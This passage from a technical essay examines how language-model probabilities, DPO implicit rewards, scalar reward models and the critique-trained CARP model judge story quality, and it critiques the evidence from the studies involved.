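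Their "expected information hypothesis" applies similar reasoning to writing. People expect a text to carry about the usual amount of information. A text with much less bores them, and one with much more is hard to follow. The comparison is an analogy rather than a proof, because the theorem behind the coin example makes assumptions that ordinary language models don't meet.

To test the hypothesis on stories, Meister and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-2 on human-written stories and generated new ones, using some methods that search for the most probable text and others that sample at random. Five annotators rated each story for fluency and naturalness. The information content of the human-written stories and the best-rated generated ones clustered around the model's entropy, while the worst-rated ones mostly had much less information. Stories within one standard deviation of the entropy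 had significantly higher ratings on average than those outside it. The pattern also held for information per token, so length alone does not explain it.

We could therefore score an ending by how close its information is to the entropy instead of by its likelihood. This would rule out the repetitions and the jumbles, but would be of little use for choosing between competent drafts. Texts sampled from a model have, on average, information equal to the entropy, whether they are good or bad. The tearful ending and the tea ending could easily both fall within the normal range. Meister and colleagues treat human-like text as necessary but not sufficient for quality.

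### Likelihood after preference training

All these experiments used models that nobody had trained on human preferences. Most chatbots have since had such training. In theory, it multiplies the probability of each text by a factor that grows with the text's reward:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x,y)/β ) / Z(x)

Here x is the prompt and y is the text. The reference model, π_ref, is the generator before preference training, and π is the generator afterwards. The reward is r, and a smaller β gives the reward more weight. Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one.

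*A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (Tan, Valvoda and colleagues, 2024) uses this formula to derive a trade-off between average reward and average log-probability under the original model. Taking logarithms gives log π = log π_ref + r/β − log Z. In a large batch of texts sampled from the trained generator, the average of log π is very close to minus the entropy, so it barely changes from one batch to another. A batch with a lower average log π_ref must therefore have a higher average r/β. If one batch is on average 3 nats less probable under the original model than another, its average reward must be about 3β higher.

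They checked this with a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, generating 2,000 answers with each of 25 combinations of sampling method and temperature. Higher temperatures make improbable tokens more frequent. Reward rose with likelihood under the original model for single answers, with a rank correlation of 0.38, but fell as likelihood rose for whole batches, with a correlation of −0.93, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox.

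So likelihood may help slightly in choosing between two answers, but it may mislead a developer who is choosing between two ways of generating them. A developer who compared settings by average likelihood would tend to pick the ones that the reward model scores lowest. The correlation of −0.93 is weaker evidence than it looks, because Tan and colleagues created most of their batches by resampling the same 25 sets of answers. They also measured quality with the reward model used in training, not by asking readers.

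Preference training might also affect how a model judges text. If it makes a model's own writing more predictable, the model may also come to rate predictable writing higher when it serves as a judge, and its ratings would then be little better than measuring likelihood. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this in September 2026 on two open model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, whose developers published the model after each stage of training: the base model, then a version trained to imitate example answers, then one trained on preferences.

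The models' writing became more predictable after training. Surprisal per token, measured by a base model from the other family, fell by 24% to 25% for Zephyr's stories and by 7% to 9% for OLMo-2's. Most of this change came from training the models to imitate example answers, before any training on preferences.

The effect of predictability on the models' judgments hardly changed between versions. Each version compared 200 pairs of stories from the other family, and Nik Khah and Bahreini measured how much its choice depended on predictability when length was held constant. When asked which story was better, the untrained OLMo-2 model favoured the more predictable one by about 2 percentage points in a typical pair, and the final version favoured it only slightly more. Zephyr leaned very slightly the other way. Some drift is possible, but probably no more than 2.7 points in a typical pair and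 about 5 points in the pairs that differed most in predictability.

This is good evidence that a judge's verdict and its likelihood are different quantities, at least in models of this size. It doesn't settle which way the judges lean. The two stories in a pair always came from different training stages, so a taste for unpredictable stories would look the same as a taste for stories from a better-trained model. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to separate the two by having one model write less predictable stories of equal quality, but couldn't manage it:

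- When they asked the model for an improbable story, its stories were no less predictable than before.
- When they raised the sampling temperature, the stories became much less predictable, but some fell apart. In one, a river that has not existed for centuries is later said to have been erased from a map.
- When they picked the least predictable of several ordinary stories, two of the four they read had serious breaks in logic.

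The two researchers read eight pairs of stories without knowing which story was which, and preferred the more predictable one in six. The sample is very small, but it suggests that a judge that favours predictable stories may sometimes be favouring coherent ones.

### A reward hidden in two probabilities

The formula for π also provides a way to train probabilities on preferences directly. To see where it comes from, consider how developers usually train a generator, or policy, on a reward model's scores. Because the reward model is unreliable on strange texts, they subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The policy should then maximise the average, over the texts it writes, of

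r(x,y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

Let π* be the policy in the formula above. The average can then be rewritten as β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π*), where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It is zero if they are identical and positive otherwise. Since Z(x) does not depend on π, the average is highest when π equals π*.

Suppose the clock story has only two possible endings. The reference model gives the tearful ending a probability of 0.8 and the tea ending 0.2. Their rewards are 0 and 2, and β is 1. Multiplying each probability by the exponential of its reward gives 0.8 and 1.478, which add up to Z = 2.278. Dividing by Z gives the new probabilities, 0.351 for the tearful ending and 0.649 for the tea ending.

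Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which the 2023 paper of that name introduced, turns this calculation round. If we know the probabilities before and after training, we can work out the reward that would have produced the change:

r(x,y) = β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

For the tea ending, log(0.649/0.2) is 1.177, and for the tearful ending, log(0.351/0.8) is −0.823. Both are 0.823 below the true rewards, because log Z is 0.823. The difference between them is 2, the same as the difference between the true rewards.

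In real use, Z is a sum over every text the model could write, which no one can compute. But Z depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both texts in a pair and disappears when we subtract one reward from the other. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the reward as identified up to this constant for each prompt, which is the c(x) of InfoNCE in another form. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry loss gives the DPO loss:

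loss = −log σ( β log[ π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen) ] − β log[ π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected) ] )

All these probabilities are conditional on the prompt. Developers can now train the policy on people's choices in a single stage, without a separate reward model. This also gives them a preference model, because β log(π/π_ref), called the implicit reward, is a score for any text.

Like PMI, the implicit reward compares two probabilities of the same text, so common phrases have no built-in advantage. "I don't know" is probable under both the policy and the reference model, and it scores above zero only if preference training has made it more probable. But PMI computes the second probability without the story, whereas DPO keeps the prompt and uses the reference model, which has not had the preference training.

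Because Z cancels only when two answers are compared, DPO can't learn from a rating of a single answer, as *GIFT* (2025) points out. The derivation also assumes that the policy can represent π*. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) constructs a case in which it can't. Three answers, A, B and C, have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, but the policy has a single parameter, which can raise A's score only by lowering B's equally, while C's score stays at zero. If most of the comparisons are between A and C, people will usually choose A, and training will raise it. This lowers B, the best answer, and the average reward falls. A scalar reward model that could score each answer separately would not have this problem. The example proves that DPO can go wrong in this way, but it doesn't show that this happens often, since large language models have billions of parameters and far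 more freedom.

### Several answers with ratings

DPO uses two answers at a time, but many datasets contain more. UltraFeedback has about 64,000 instructions, each with four answers that GPT-4 rated from 0 to 10. A developer who keeps the best answer and one other for DPO discards half the answers and all the ratings.

InfoNCA, the loss that Chen and colleagues derived from InfoNCE, uses all of them. It divides the ratings by a constant α and turns them into target shares with a softmax. Another softmax turns the policy's implicit rewards into predicted shares, and the loss is lowest when the two sets of shares agree. For ratings of 9, 8, 6 and 3 and an α of 2, the target shares are 53%, 32%, 12% and 3%. As α approaches zero, the best answer's share approaches 100% and the loss becomes ordinary InfoNCE with one positive, which is the DPO loss when there are only two answers.

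The target shares depend on the size of the ratings as well as their order. Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Multi-Preference Optimization* that this makes InfoNCA sensitive to noisy ratings. Their loss uses the ratings mainly to split the answers into an accepted and a rejected group. In the example, the average rating is 6.5, so the answers rated 9 and 8 form the accepted group. Training then raises that group's share of the total strength, where each answer's strength is the exponential of its implicit reward. The loss doesn't depend on which accepted answer contributes the strength, so training could reduce it by strengthening only the answer rated 8. A weighted version gives more influence to answers whose ratings are far from the average.

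DPO and InfoNCA depend only on differences between scores, so training can make the preferred text less probable along with the rejected one, and in practice it often does. Suppose the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected endings start at −40 and −42, and training moves them to −45 and −60. With β = 0.1, the implicit rewards both start at 0 and fall to −0.5 and −1.8. The gap between them grows from 0 to 1.3, so the DPO loss falls from 0.693 to 0.241, but the policy is now about 150 times less likely to write the chosen ending. The lost probability has gone to other texts that no one has compared.

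One likely reason is that the two endings share many words and the same parameters compute both probabilities, so lowering one often lowers the other.

Chen and colleagues prevent this with NCA, their loss based on noise-contrastive estimation. If wᵢ is an answer's target share, sᵢ its implicit reward and K the number of answers, then

loss = −Σᵢ [ wᵢ log σ(sᵢ) + (1/K) log σ(−sᵢ) ]

The first term pushes the answer's implicit reward up and the second pushes it down. At the start of training, when every sᵢ is zero, the upward push is stronger for answers whose target share is above 1/K. In the example, K is 4, so the scores of the answers with target shares of 53% and 32% rise, and those of the answers with 12% and 3% fall. If each score could move freely, it would settle at log(K·wᵢ), which is 0.76 for the best answer and −2.2 for the worst. The best answer's score is then above zero, so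 the policy gives it a higher probability than the reference model does.

The difference mattered most in reasoning, coding and mathematics. Chen and colleagues trained Mixtral-8×7B, an open model, on pairs of right and wrong solutions. Its average over eight tests fell from 56.3 to 50.1 with DPO and rose to 57.9 with NCA. In such tasks, the preferred answer is often the correct one, so making it less probable does obvious harm. The results were much closer in tests of general instruction-following, which used GPT-4 as the judge and all four rated answers from UltraFeedback. InfoNCA scored slightly better than DPO on both tests, while NCA scored slightly better on one and slightly worse on the other. Chen and colleagues suggest that DPO may suit tasks such as role-play, where no single answer is right. Story writing seems to be another such task.

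These results concern text the policies generated. When we use a policy only to judge text, the probabilities of the chosen and rejected texts can both fall without harm, as long as the chosen text still scores higher.

### Do DPO models judge better than scalar reward models?

A scalar reward model and a DPO model can start from the same language model and learn from the same pairs with the same loss. They differ only in that the scalar model computes its score from its internal representation of the whole text, while the DPO model computes its score from token probabilities.

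Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, compared the two kinds of model on a test of 1,327 prompts in chat, safety, mathematics and code. In most of the test, the same model, GPT-4o from OpenAI, wrote both answers to a prompt, and one of them contained an error, sometimes a single wrong word. Each answer came in three styles: short, long, and long with formatting. Every style of the right answer met every style of the wrong one, so a preference for long or short answers could not help much. The models came from a series called Tulu 2.5, with one DPO model and one scalar model for each of four preference datasets. Their pairwise accuracy in per cent was:

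| Training data | Scalar reward model | DPO model | DPO model without the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 60.1 | 62.1 | 54.4 |
| StackExchange | 56.9 | 59.9 | 53.6 |
| Nectar | 54.1 | 58.8 | 44.6 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 52.2 | 57.5 | 47.8 |

The DPO model won on all four datasets, by 2 to 5 points. Its score captures people's preferences through the change in an answer's probability from the reference model to the trained policy. The last column gives the accuracy without the reference model, when the score is just the trained policy's log-probability of the answer. That accuracy is close to the 50% expected from guessing, so even after preference training, probability alone was almost useless for predicting people's preferences on this test.

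Other comparisons favoured the scalar model. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compared the two kinds of model by training both on one dataset and testing them on that dataset and five others. On new examples from the training dataset, they were about equally good, with the scalar model ahead in 52% of experiments. On the other datasets, the scalar model was ahead in over 90% of experiments, and the DPO model's accuracy was 3 points lower on average and 7 points lower at worst.

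The DPO model was worse at judging answers than the scalar model, and its labels were also less useful for training. Lin and colleagues used each kind of reward model to label new answers, then trained a small generator on the labels. The generator initially won 10.1% of comparisons with GPT-4. After two rounds, it won 13.9% when trained on the scalar model's labels and 11.1% when trained on the DPO model's.

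Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, looked for the cause. They trained both kinds of model from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using UltraFeedback for one set of experiments and mathematics problems for another. They then tested them on new examples of the same kind, on the same kind of material in different words, and on other subjects. For the UltraFeedback models, the rewording consisted of paraphrases and translations into French and Spanish. The average accuracies in per cent were:

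| Trained on | Tested on | Scalar reward model | DPO-style model |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | New examples | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | Reworded answers | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics | New examples | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics | Differently worded mathematics | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

Razin and colleagues conclude that the implicit reward depends too heavily on particular words. For example, training can raise the implicit reward of "She made tea" as an ending to the clock story by making "made" more probable after "She". But the probabilities of all possible next words must add up to one, so "put" becomes less probable, and the score of "She put the kettle on" may fall although it describes much the same action. In a scalar model, the two sentences have similar internal representations,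 so raising one sentence's score tends to raise the other's.

In a small experiment, Razin and colleagues trained scalar and DPO-style models to prefer answers that agreed with a statement over answers that disagreed, using only four wordings of each. Both kinds of model were perfect on those wordings. On paraphrases, the scalar models were still perfect, but the DPO-style models were right only about 2% of the time. This is far worse than guessing, so training had taught the DPO-style models to prefer the wrong paraphrases. Eight fixed wordings are an extreme case, and the effect was much smaller with the varied answers in UltraFeedback.

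Razin and colleagues also tested another explanation, that a DPO model is a worse judge because it is also a generator, and writing a good answer is often harder than recognising one. They trained models to recognise a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start, which is easy to check but hard to find. The DPO-style model recognised correct routes 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than the scalar model, but never wrote one. A DPO model therefore doesn't need to learn to write good answers in order to judge them.

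These findings may explain why *RM-Bench* found the opposite. Mathematics and code make up half of its average score, while most of its training datasets are general conversation. Razin and colleagues also found the DPO-style model ahead in a similar case. Lin and colleagues tested mostly on other conversations and on summaries, where the subject matter was closer to the training data but the wording differed. No one seems to have tested this explanation directly, and the Tulu models, at 13 billion parameters, were also larger than those in the other two studies.

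Stories are probably closer to the unfavourable case for DPO. Two readers' favourite endings may share the same virtues but few words, so a preference model for stories has to recognise those virtues in wording it has never seen. The most recent figures are consistent with this. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models handle diverse preferences, reports a pairwise accuracy on writing of 56.0% for a DPO model with 8 billion parameters and 60.6% to 67.7% for four scalar reward models of about the same size. This is weaker evidence because the models were trained on different data, so the gap can't be attributed to the scoring method alone.

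## How well did a model trained on story critiques match readers?

The preference models compared so far learned from people's choices between texts. In 2021, Matiana and colleagues at EleutherAI instead trained a bi-encoder, CARP (Contrastive Authoring and Reviewing Pairing), on critics' comments about particular story passages. CARP learned to match passages with critiques, much as CLIP matches images with captions. On seven very short stories, CARP's scores were closer to readers' opinions than the scores of a language model about eight times its size. The result is hard to interpret because the study did not report how close guesses would have been if they ignored the stories.

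### A dataset of margin notes

The Story-Critique Dataset contains 1,378,696 critiques of more than 80,000 unpublished stories, or about 17 per story. Matiana and colleagues split the stories into passages and paired each critique with the passage it refers to.

Many critics quote the words they are discussing. A critic of the clock story might write, "'Set the clock going again, ten minutes slow' is a lovely touch." A model could match this to the right passage by looking for the same words, without learning anything about what makes the line good. Matiana and colleagues therefore compared each critique with its passage and replaced any shared phrase of four or more words with a quotation marker. They could not rely on quotation marks, because some critics quote without them and others use them for suggested rewordings. They set the minimum at four words because shorter matches are often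 common phrases.

Names give away the answer in the same way, and they can also identify an author who wants to stay anonymous, so software replaced names in passages and critiques with numbered generic ones, such as "Sam1". A manual check of 200 replacements found no missed names. The team also dropped about 75,000 pairs in which the passage or critique had fewer than eight characters (e.g. "lol" or "good"). They cut long passages to 512 tokens (a few hundred words).

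An automatic classifier rated 32% of the critiques as positive, compared with 67% of the comments in WritingPrompts, an older dataset of stories written to prompts. Negative critiques were also twice as long on average as positive ones, so CARP had far more detailed criticism than detailed praise to learn from. Only about 3% of the negative critiques scored above a very low threshold for insults, compared with 17% in WritingPrompts.

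Outsiders can't examine the critiques. Matiana and colleagues promised in an early version of the paper to publish the anonymised data, but later left that decision to the hosts of the stories, who did not want to be named. A year later, *Robust Preference Learning for Storytelling via Contrastive Reinforcement Learning* (Castricato, Havrilla and colleagues, 2022) reported that licensing problems still prevented a release. Other researchers can try the method on their own data using the public training code in EleutherAI's *magiCARP*, but they can't repeat the study without the critiques.

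### Training CARP

CARP has two encoders, one for passages and one for critiques. Both start from RoBERTa, which was pretrained to fill in hidden words. Each encoder adds up RoBERTa's token vectors for a text and converts the sum into one vector of 2,048 numbers. As in CLIP, the score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, and the loss is symmetric InfoNCE with a learned temperature.

Each batch contained 2,048 pairs, too many to fit easily into memory, so Matiana and colleagues first computed all the vectors and then worked out the corrections in smaller pieces. The batches were still only a sixteenth the size of CLIP's, and *What Makes Synthetic Hard Negatives Work in Vision-Language Pretraining?* (2026) explains that small batches weaken a model of this kind.

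The team trained three sizes of CARP and tested them on 1,000 pairs they had held back. These are the results after 1,400 steps, a little over two passes through the data:

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Loss | Equivalent number of choices | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARP-Tiny | 58 | 5.06 | 158 | 14.2% |
| CARP-Base | 252 | 4.76 | 117 | 14.8% |
| CARP-Large | 715 | 4.51 | 91 | 17.6% |

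The fourth column is the exponential of the loss, assuming the loss is averaged over both directions, as in CLIP. A model guessing at random among 91 items would have the same loss as CARP-Large. If all 1,000 held-back pairs competed, guessing would be right 0.1% of the time, so even the smallest model had learned a great deal.

Matiana and colleagues suggest that CARP benefits from scale, based on these results and the later test with readers. The falling loss supports this claim better than the accuracy does. More than quadrupling the parameters from CARP-Tiny to CARP-Base produced only six more correct matches in 1,000, which could easily be chance.

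Some of the accuracy probably comes from recognising what a passage is about. Masking removes names and long quotations, but a critique that mentions a goose is still easy to match with the only passage in the batch about a goose. Critiques of other passages from the same story would be harder negatives, but they rarely appear. If the batches were random, only about one pair in 40 would share its batch with another pair from the same story.

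### Scoring a story against a new criterion

Once trained, CARP can score a story against a criterion even if no stories have been labelled for it. The user writes the criterion as a critique, such as "This kind of drags on", and CARP measures how similar the critique's vector is to the story's. The wording affects the score, so Matiana and colleagues used another language model, Pegasus, to paraphrase each critique four ways and averaged the similarities.

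Sometimes the best wording for testing a criterion doesn't describe it. A smiley face works as a test of whether a passage is generally sound, because these critics often left one when they liked a passage. Critics who opened with a quotation were usually about to complain about wording or grammar, so a quotation marker can test for those errors. "Show, don't tell" detects a lack of action, but Matiana and colleagues advise using it sparingly because the complaint often depends on the rest of the story.

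These examples fit the interpretation of the score as PMI, so anyone choosing the wording of a criterion needs to know how the critics wrote. If the critics seldom discussed a criterion, or used other terms for it, its score may be unreliable, and no one could tell this from the score alone.

### Wrongly labelled negatives

Even a perfect model would have an accuracy far below 100% on this task, because many critiques suit more than one passage. If a critique suits 1% of all passages as well as it suits its own, it suits about 20 of the 2,047 others in its batch. The loss wrongly counts these 20 as negatives, and researchers call them false negatives.

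For such a critique, a perfect model could only pick at random among the 21 or so passages that fit, so it would choose the one paired with the critique about 5% of the time. Among 1,000 held-back pairs, fewer passages would fit, and it would succeed about 10% of the time. A perfect model would have the same 17.6% accuracy as CARP-Large if every critique fitted about one passage in 175. We can't tell from the accuracy alone whether CARP was mediocre at matching specific critiques or excellent at matching vague ones.

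Wrong labels harm the scores less than they harm the accuracy. The derivation of PMI assumes random negatives, so it already allows for some that fit the critique. But in a single batch, the loss raises the score of one passage that a critique fits and lowers the scores of the 20 others that fit. These errors cancel only over many batches, and CARP was trained on each pair about twice.

Castricato and colleagues clustered CARP's critique vectors, which gives a rough indication of how often critiques repeat each other. They obtained 91 groups, most of them about a recognisable feature such as imagery, dialogue or humour. Half of the critiques did not fall into any group, so the average group contains about 0.55% of the critiques, or 11 in a batch of 2,048. Many of these 11 will be genuine negatives, because two remarks about dialogue are not interchangeable. But stories in the dataset commonly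 fitted several groups, which adds wrong labels of another kind, since a passage that drags may also need more imagery.

Nobody seems to have counted the wrong labels in the critique data, but Chun, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *ECCV Caption*, did so for photographs. In MS-COCO, a standard test of matching images and captions, each caption is labeled as matching only one image, even though a caption like "A herd of zebras standing together in the field" obviously suits more. They used five models to propose further matches, asked people to check them, and found that the average caption fit 8.5 images.

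They then re-ranked 25 models using the corrected labels and a measure that gives credit for finding all the matching images. The new ranking's correlation with the one from a version of the old test was only 0.47, where 1 would mean the same order. The new measure accounts for part of the change, but the share of matches labeled correct in the old test can evidently be a poor guide to which model matches best.

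*RzenEmbed* (2025) describes one of several later remedies, used to train a search model, which leaves a negative out of the loss if it is too similar to the positive. For a passage with the critique "This kind of drags on", this rule would exclude "This drags" but not "Could use more visual imagery", which might fit the passage just as well. Filtering would also change the meaning of the score, since interpreting it as PMI depends on unfiltered negatives.

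*SentZero* (2026) deals with chest X-rays, where reports on different patients often describe the same finding. Its training method detects sentences that also apply to another patient's image and adds a second loss that ties them to the relevant parts of that image. This should work best when the same statements recur, as in medical reports, but story critics vary their wording much more.

A more thorough remedy is to have a language model check the labels. Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, did this for data used to train search models. GPT-4o-mini looked for negatives that in fact answered the question, and the more reliable GPT-4o checked what it found. In MS MARCO, the largest dataset, more than half of the training examples contained at least one. Thakur and colleagues then trained a small search model on three corrected versions of the data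 and tested it on 16 collections, using a measure on which 1 is perfect:

| Treatment of wrongly labelled negatives | Average score |
|---|---|
| Leave them in | 0.508 |
| Discard every example that contains one | 0.506 |
| Discard only the wrong negatives | 0.511 |
| Relabel them as positives | 0.515 |

Relabelling helped more on the seven collections with no counterpart in the training data, where it raised the score from 0.425 to 0.445. But these negatives were hard negatives, chosen for their similarity to the question. According to the survey *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (2026), wrong labels are a much bigger problem with hard negatives than with random ones from the same batch, like CARP's, so relabelling might have helped CARP less. Checking all of CARP's negatives would also have been impractical, because one batch of 2,048 contains about 4.2 million mismatched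 pairs.

### The test with readers

For their main test, Matiana and colleagues collected seven stories from colleagues who did not know about CARP. They recruited 200 college-educated native speakers of English and gave each of them three stories, which works out at about 86 readers per story. The readers chose from the same nine reviews for every story:

- This kind of drags on.
- This is a bit too short.
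- This is too cheery.
- This is really depressing.
- This is really exciting.
- This is boring.
- This ending leaves things too open.
- This ending feels abrupt.
- Could use more visual imagery.

The instructions encouraged readers to select at least two, and on average they selected 3.2.

The paper's appendix contains seven passages of three to six sentences each, which appear to be the test stories. At least four contradict themselves. In one, a man finds that he has forgotten to buy eggs, then takes three from the fridge. In another, a goose enjoys a warm swim in a pond covered with thick ice. In a third, a woman drives to the beach in a sports car but climbs off a motorcycle when she arrives. In a fourth, a hiker sets out in light snow and soon suffers from the summer heat. None of the nine reviews allowed readers to point out these contradictions, the most obvious fault in the stories,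 so the test can't show whether CARP detects them.

The baselines were three versions of GPT-J, EleutherAI's text generator with 6 billion parameters:

- One version, fine-tuned on the Story-Critique Dataset, had learned to write a critique after each passage.
- Another had no fine-tuning and used a prompt in the same format, with two passages and critiques as examples.
- The last also had no fine-tuning. Its prompt presented the task as a multiple-choice quiz, with the nine reviews as the options.

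The score of a review was its likelihood per byte, given the story.

Matiana and colleagues converted the readers' votes and each model's nine scores into shares that add up to one, then measured the cosine similarity between the two sets of shares for each story. CARP matched the readers more closely than all three versions of GPT-J, and the larger CARP models did better than the smaller ones. CARP-Large reached a similarity of 0.9 in some cases. The fine-tuned GPT-J did worst of the three baselines, although it had learned from the same critiques as CARP.

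### How close would a guess have come?

A cosine similarity of 0.9 sounds high, but the measure is generous to anyone who guesses that all nine reviews are equally popular. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that readers give three of the reviews 20% of the votes each and the other six 6.7% each. A flat guess gives every review 11.1%. Its cosine similarity with the readers' shares is

1 / ( 3 × √(3 × 0.2² + 6 × 0.067²) ) = 0.87

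The flat guess is the same for every story, yet on these numbers it comes close to CARP's best results. Because shares can't be negative, a flat list points in roughly the same direction as the readers' list unless readers concentrate their votes on one or two reviews.

The actual calculation was more complicated than this example. For each story, Matiana and colleagues subtracted the lowest of the nine scores from all of them and then applied a softmax. The subtraction doesn't change the result, because a softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The softmax has a very large effect, which depends on the units of the votes.

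Their description suggests that they used the number of votes. In that case, a review that leads every other by five votes gets over 90% of the total, because the exponential of 5 is 148. The data for each story then shows little more than which review was most popular, and a guess that gives every review equal weight has a similarity of only about 0.35. A similarity of 0.9 would then be a real success, but only at picking the readers' favourite review out of nine.

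But if Matiana and colleagues used the share of readers who chose each review, the softmax makes the nine shares almost equal. With 3.2 choices per reader, the invented votes correspond to 64% of readers for each of the three popular reviews and 21% for each of the others. The flat guess would then score 0.98, so a model that scored 0.9 would have done worse than the flat guess. They do not say which units they used.

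Comparing CARP with a guess that ignores the story, scored in the same way, would settle the matter whatever the units. The flat guess could be used, but a tougher comparison is the average of the readers' votes on the other six stories, since readers probably often choose "This is a bit too short" for any four-sentence story. If CARP beat this average, its scores would have to reflect something about the individual story.

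Controls of this kind are now common. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition to predict the distribution of people's judgements of irony, sarcasm and other properties of a text. The organisers provided two baselines that ignore the text. One predicts at random, and the other gives every item the most frequent distribution in the training data.

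Knowing how well people match each other also helps in judging a model. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) compares the labels that models and people gave to speeches, using a distance that runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for no overlap. The distance from the human labels was 0.49 for a group of models and 0.75 for randomised labels. Two halves of the human annotators were 0.45 apart, so the models were much closer to human agreement than to chance. The CARP study had 86 readers per story and could easily have included the same comparison.

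### Was GPT-J at a disadvantage?

Even if CARP beat a flat guess, one problem with comparing it to GPT-J is that the shares depend on the scale of a model's scores. Suppose GPT-J's log-probabilities per byte for the nine reviews are evenly spaced from −0.5 to −0.9. The softmax turns them into shares from 13.5% down to 9.0%, which is almost a flat guess. Multiplying all nine scores by ten keeps the reviews in the same order but makes the shares run from 40% to 0.7%. The scale alone can therefore make a model appear to match readers better or worse. A rank correlation between votes and scores would have avoided this.

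The sign of GPT-J's score is also in some doubt. Matiana and colleagues describe the score as a negative log-likelihood, which is high for improbable text. Presumably they reversed the sign before the softmax, but they don't mention doing so. Without the reversal, the least probable review would have received the largest share.

A more basic problem is that the GPT-J scores had no PMI correction, so a common remark such as "This is boring" could get a high score after any story. CARP learns this correction from its in-batch negatives. Its advantage over GPT-J might therefore come from contrastive training in general, or just from this correction, which would have taken nine extra calculations to add to GPT-J.

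This may also explain why fine-tuning did not help. Matiana and colleagues print one critique by the fine-tuned GPT-J for each of the seven passages in the appendix. All seven critiques open with a quotation marker, and four recommend cutting something, including the critique of the beach story, which does not mention the motorcycle. GPT-J had learned the critics' usual form, a quotation followed by a remark about a sentence. None of the nine reviews in the test has this form, and several concern the story as a whole. Fine-tuning probably made GPT-J less likely to produce any of the nine, by amounts that depended more on their wording than on the story.

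Matiana and colleagues ask whether text generators are suitable for judging stories without further training, but leave the question open. Their results are evidence against using GPT-J with uncorrected likelihoods and short prompts, but not against using a generator's probabilities in general.

### Seven stories

Two hundred participants is a respectable number for a study of this kind, and enough to measure precisely what people thought of the stories. But they all read from the same seven, so the results don't show that CARP would match readers on other stories.

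In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark named this mistake the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) retells one of Clark's examples. One experimenter wants to show that people do better on nouns than on verbs, another wants to show the opposite, and each picks a different set of words. Both could find convincing support, because some words are easier than others for reasons unrelated to grammar. Their results would hold for the words they picked but not for nouns and verbs in general. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) explains that researchers now guard against this with statistical models that treat the words, like the participants, as a sample.

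Seven stories make a very small sample. If CARP and a version of GPT-J were equally good at matching readers, one or the other would still come out ahead on at least six of the seven stories in one study out of eight. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) surveyed human evaluations presented at a large language-processing conference in 2019 and found that 69% of them used 100 items or fewer. That was already a cause for concern, so seven is low even by the standards of the time.

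The participants gave about 600 readings, which could have covered more stories, such as 60 stories with ten readers each. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) supports this approach. It found that studies with one rating per document ranked systems more consistently than studies with half as many documents and two ratings for each.

The best balance between items and ratings per item depends on the measure, however. In simulations, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that extra items helped more when models were compared by how often one beat the other, while extra ratings per item helped more when they were compared by the average size of their errors. CARP's test needed several readers per story to estimate nine shares, but fewer than the 86 it used.

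### A fitting critique is not a preference

Readers in this study chose reviews that suited each story, and CARP's task was to predict those choices. Together with the accuracy on held-back pairs, the results are reasonable evidence that CARP learned which critiques suit which passages. The readers never compared two stories, so the study did not test whether CARP can choose the better one.

To use CARP for that purpose, a developer has to decide which critiques count in a story's favour. "This is really exciting" is probably praise, but "This is really depressing" could be either a complaint about the clock story or a compliment to it. The developer might subtract a story's score for "This is boring" from its score for "This is really exciting". To find out whether readers prefer the story with the higher result, the developer would have to ask them to choose, or use choices they have already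 made, such as those for the 2,480 story pairs that Fein and colleagues set aside for testing in LitBench.

Such a formula would be hard to write using the nine reviews. Seven of them are fairly clear complaints, but a story can deserve none of these and still be forgettable, or have an abrupt ending and too little imagery and still be memorable. Even if CARP matched every critique to the right stories, a developer would not know how much an abrupt ending matters to readers compared with a dull one.

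## What can be learned from contrasts that no one has rated?

CARP learned from more than a million critiques, each of which somebody had to write. Recording a text's origin takes much less work. The order of paragraphs in a novel is already known, and a developer who generates text knows which model wrote it. Developers can use such facts to label positives and negatives without asking anyone for an opinion. RankGen, from 2022, learned to pick out the passage that came next in a document. POLAR, from 2025, learned to tell whether two texts came from the same generator. These contrasts teach a model how well a text fits its context and whose writing it resembles, but not which of two fitting texts people would prefer.

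### Finding the passage that came next

Krishna, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *RANKGEN*, trained a bi-encoder with 1.2 billion parameters. Some versions learned only from books, and others from books, Wikipedia, news and other web pages. The training examples were prefixes of 256 words, and the positive for each was the passage of 10 to 128 words that followed it. The negatives came from two sources:

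- Passages from elsewhere in the same document are fluent and often mention the same people and places, but they don't follow from the prefix.
- Continuations by a language model usually stay on the topic, but they may repeat themselves or get facts wrong.

Krishna and colleagues fine-tuned T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model from Google, on half of their data. They then used it to generate the machine-written negatives, one continuation for each prefix in the other half.

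RankGen turns every prefix and continuation into a vector. Its score is the dot product of the two vectors, which is their cosine similarity multiplied by their lengths. The loss for prefix number i is

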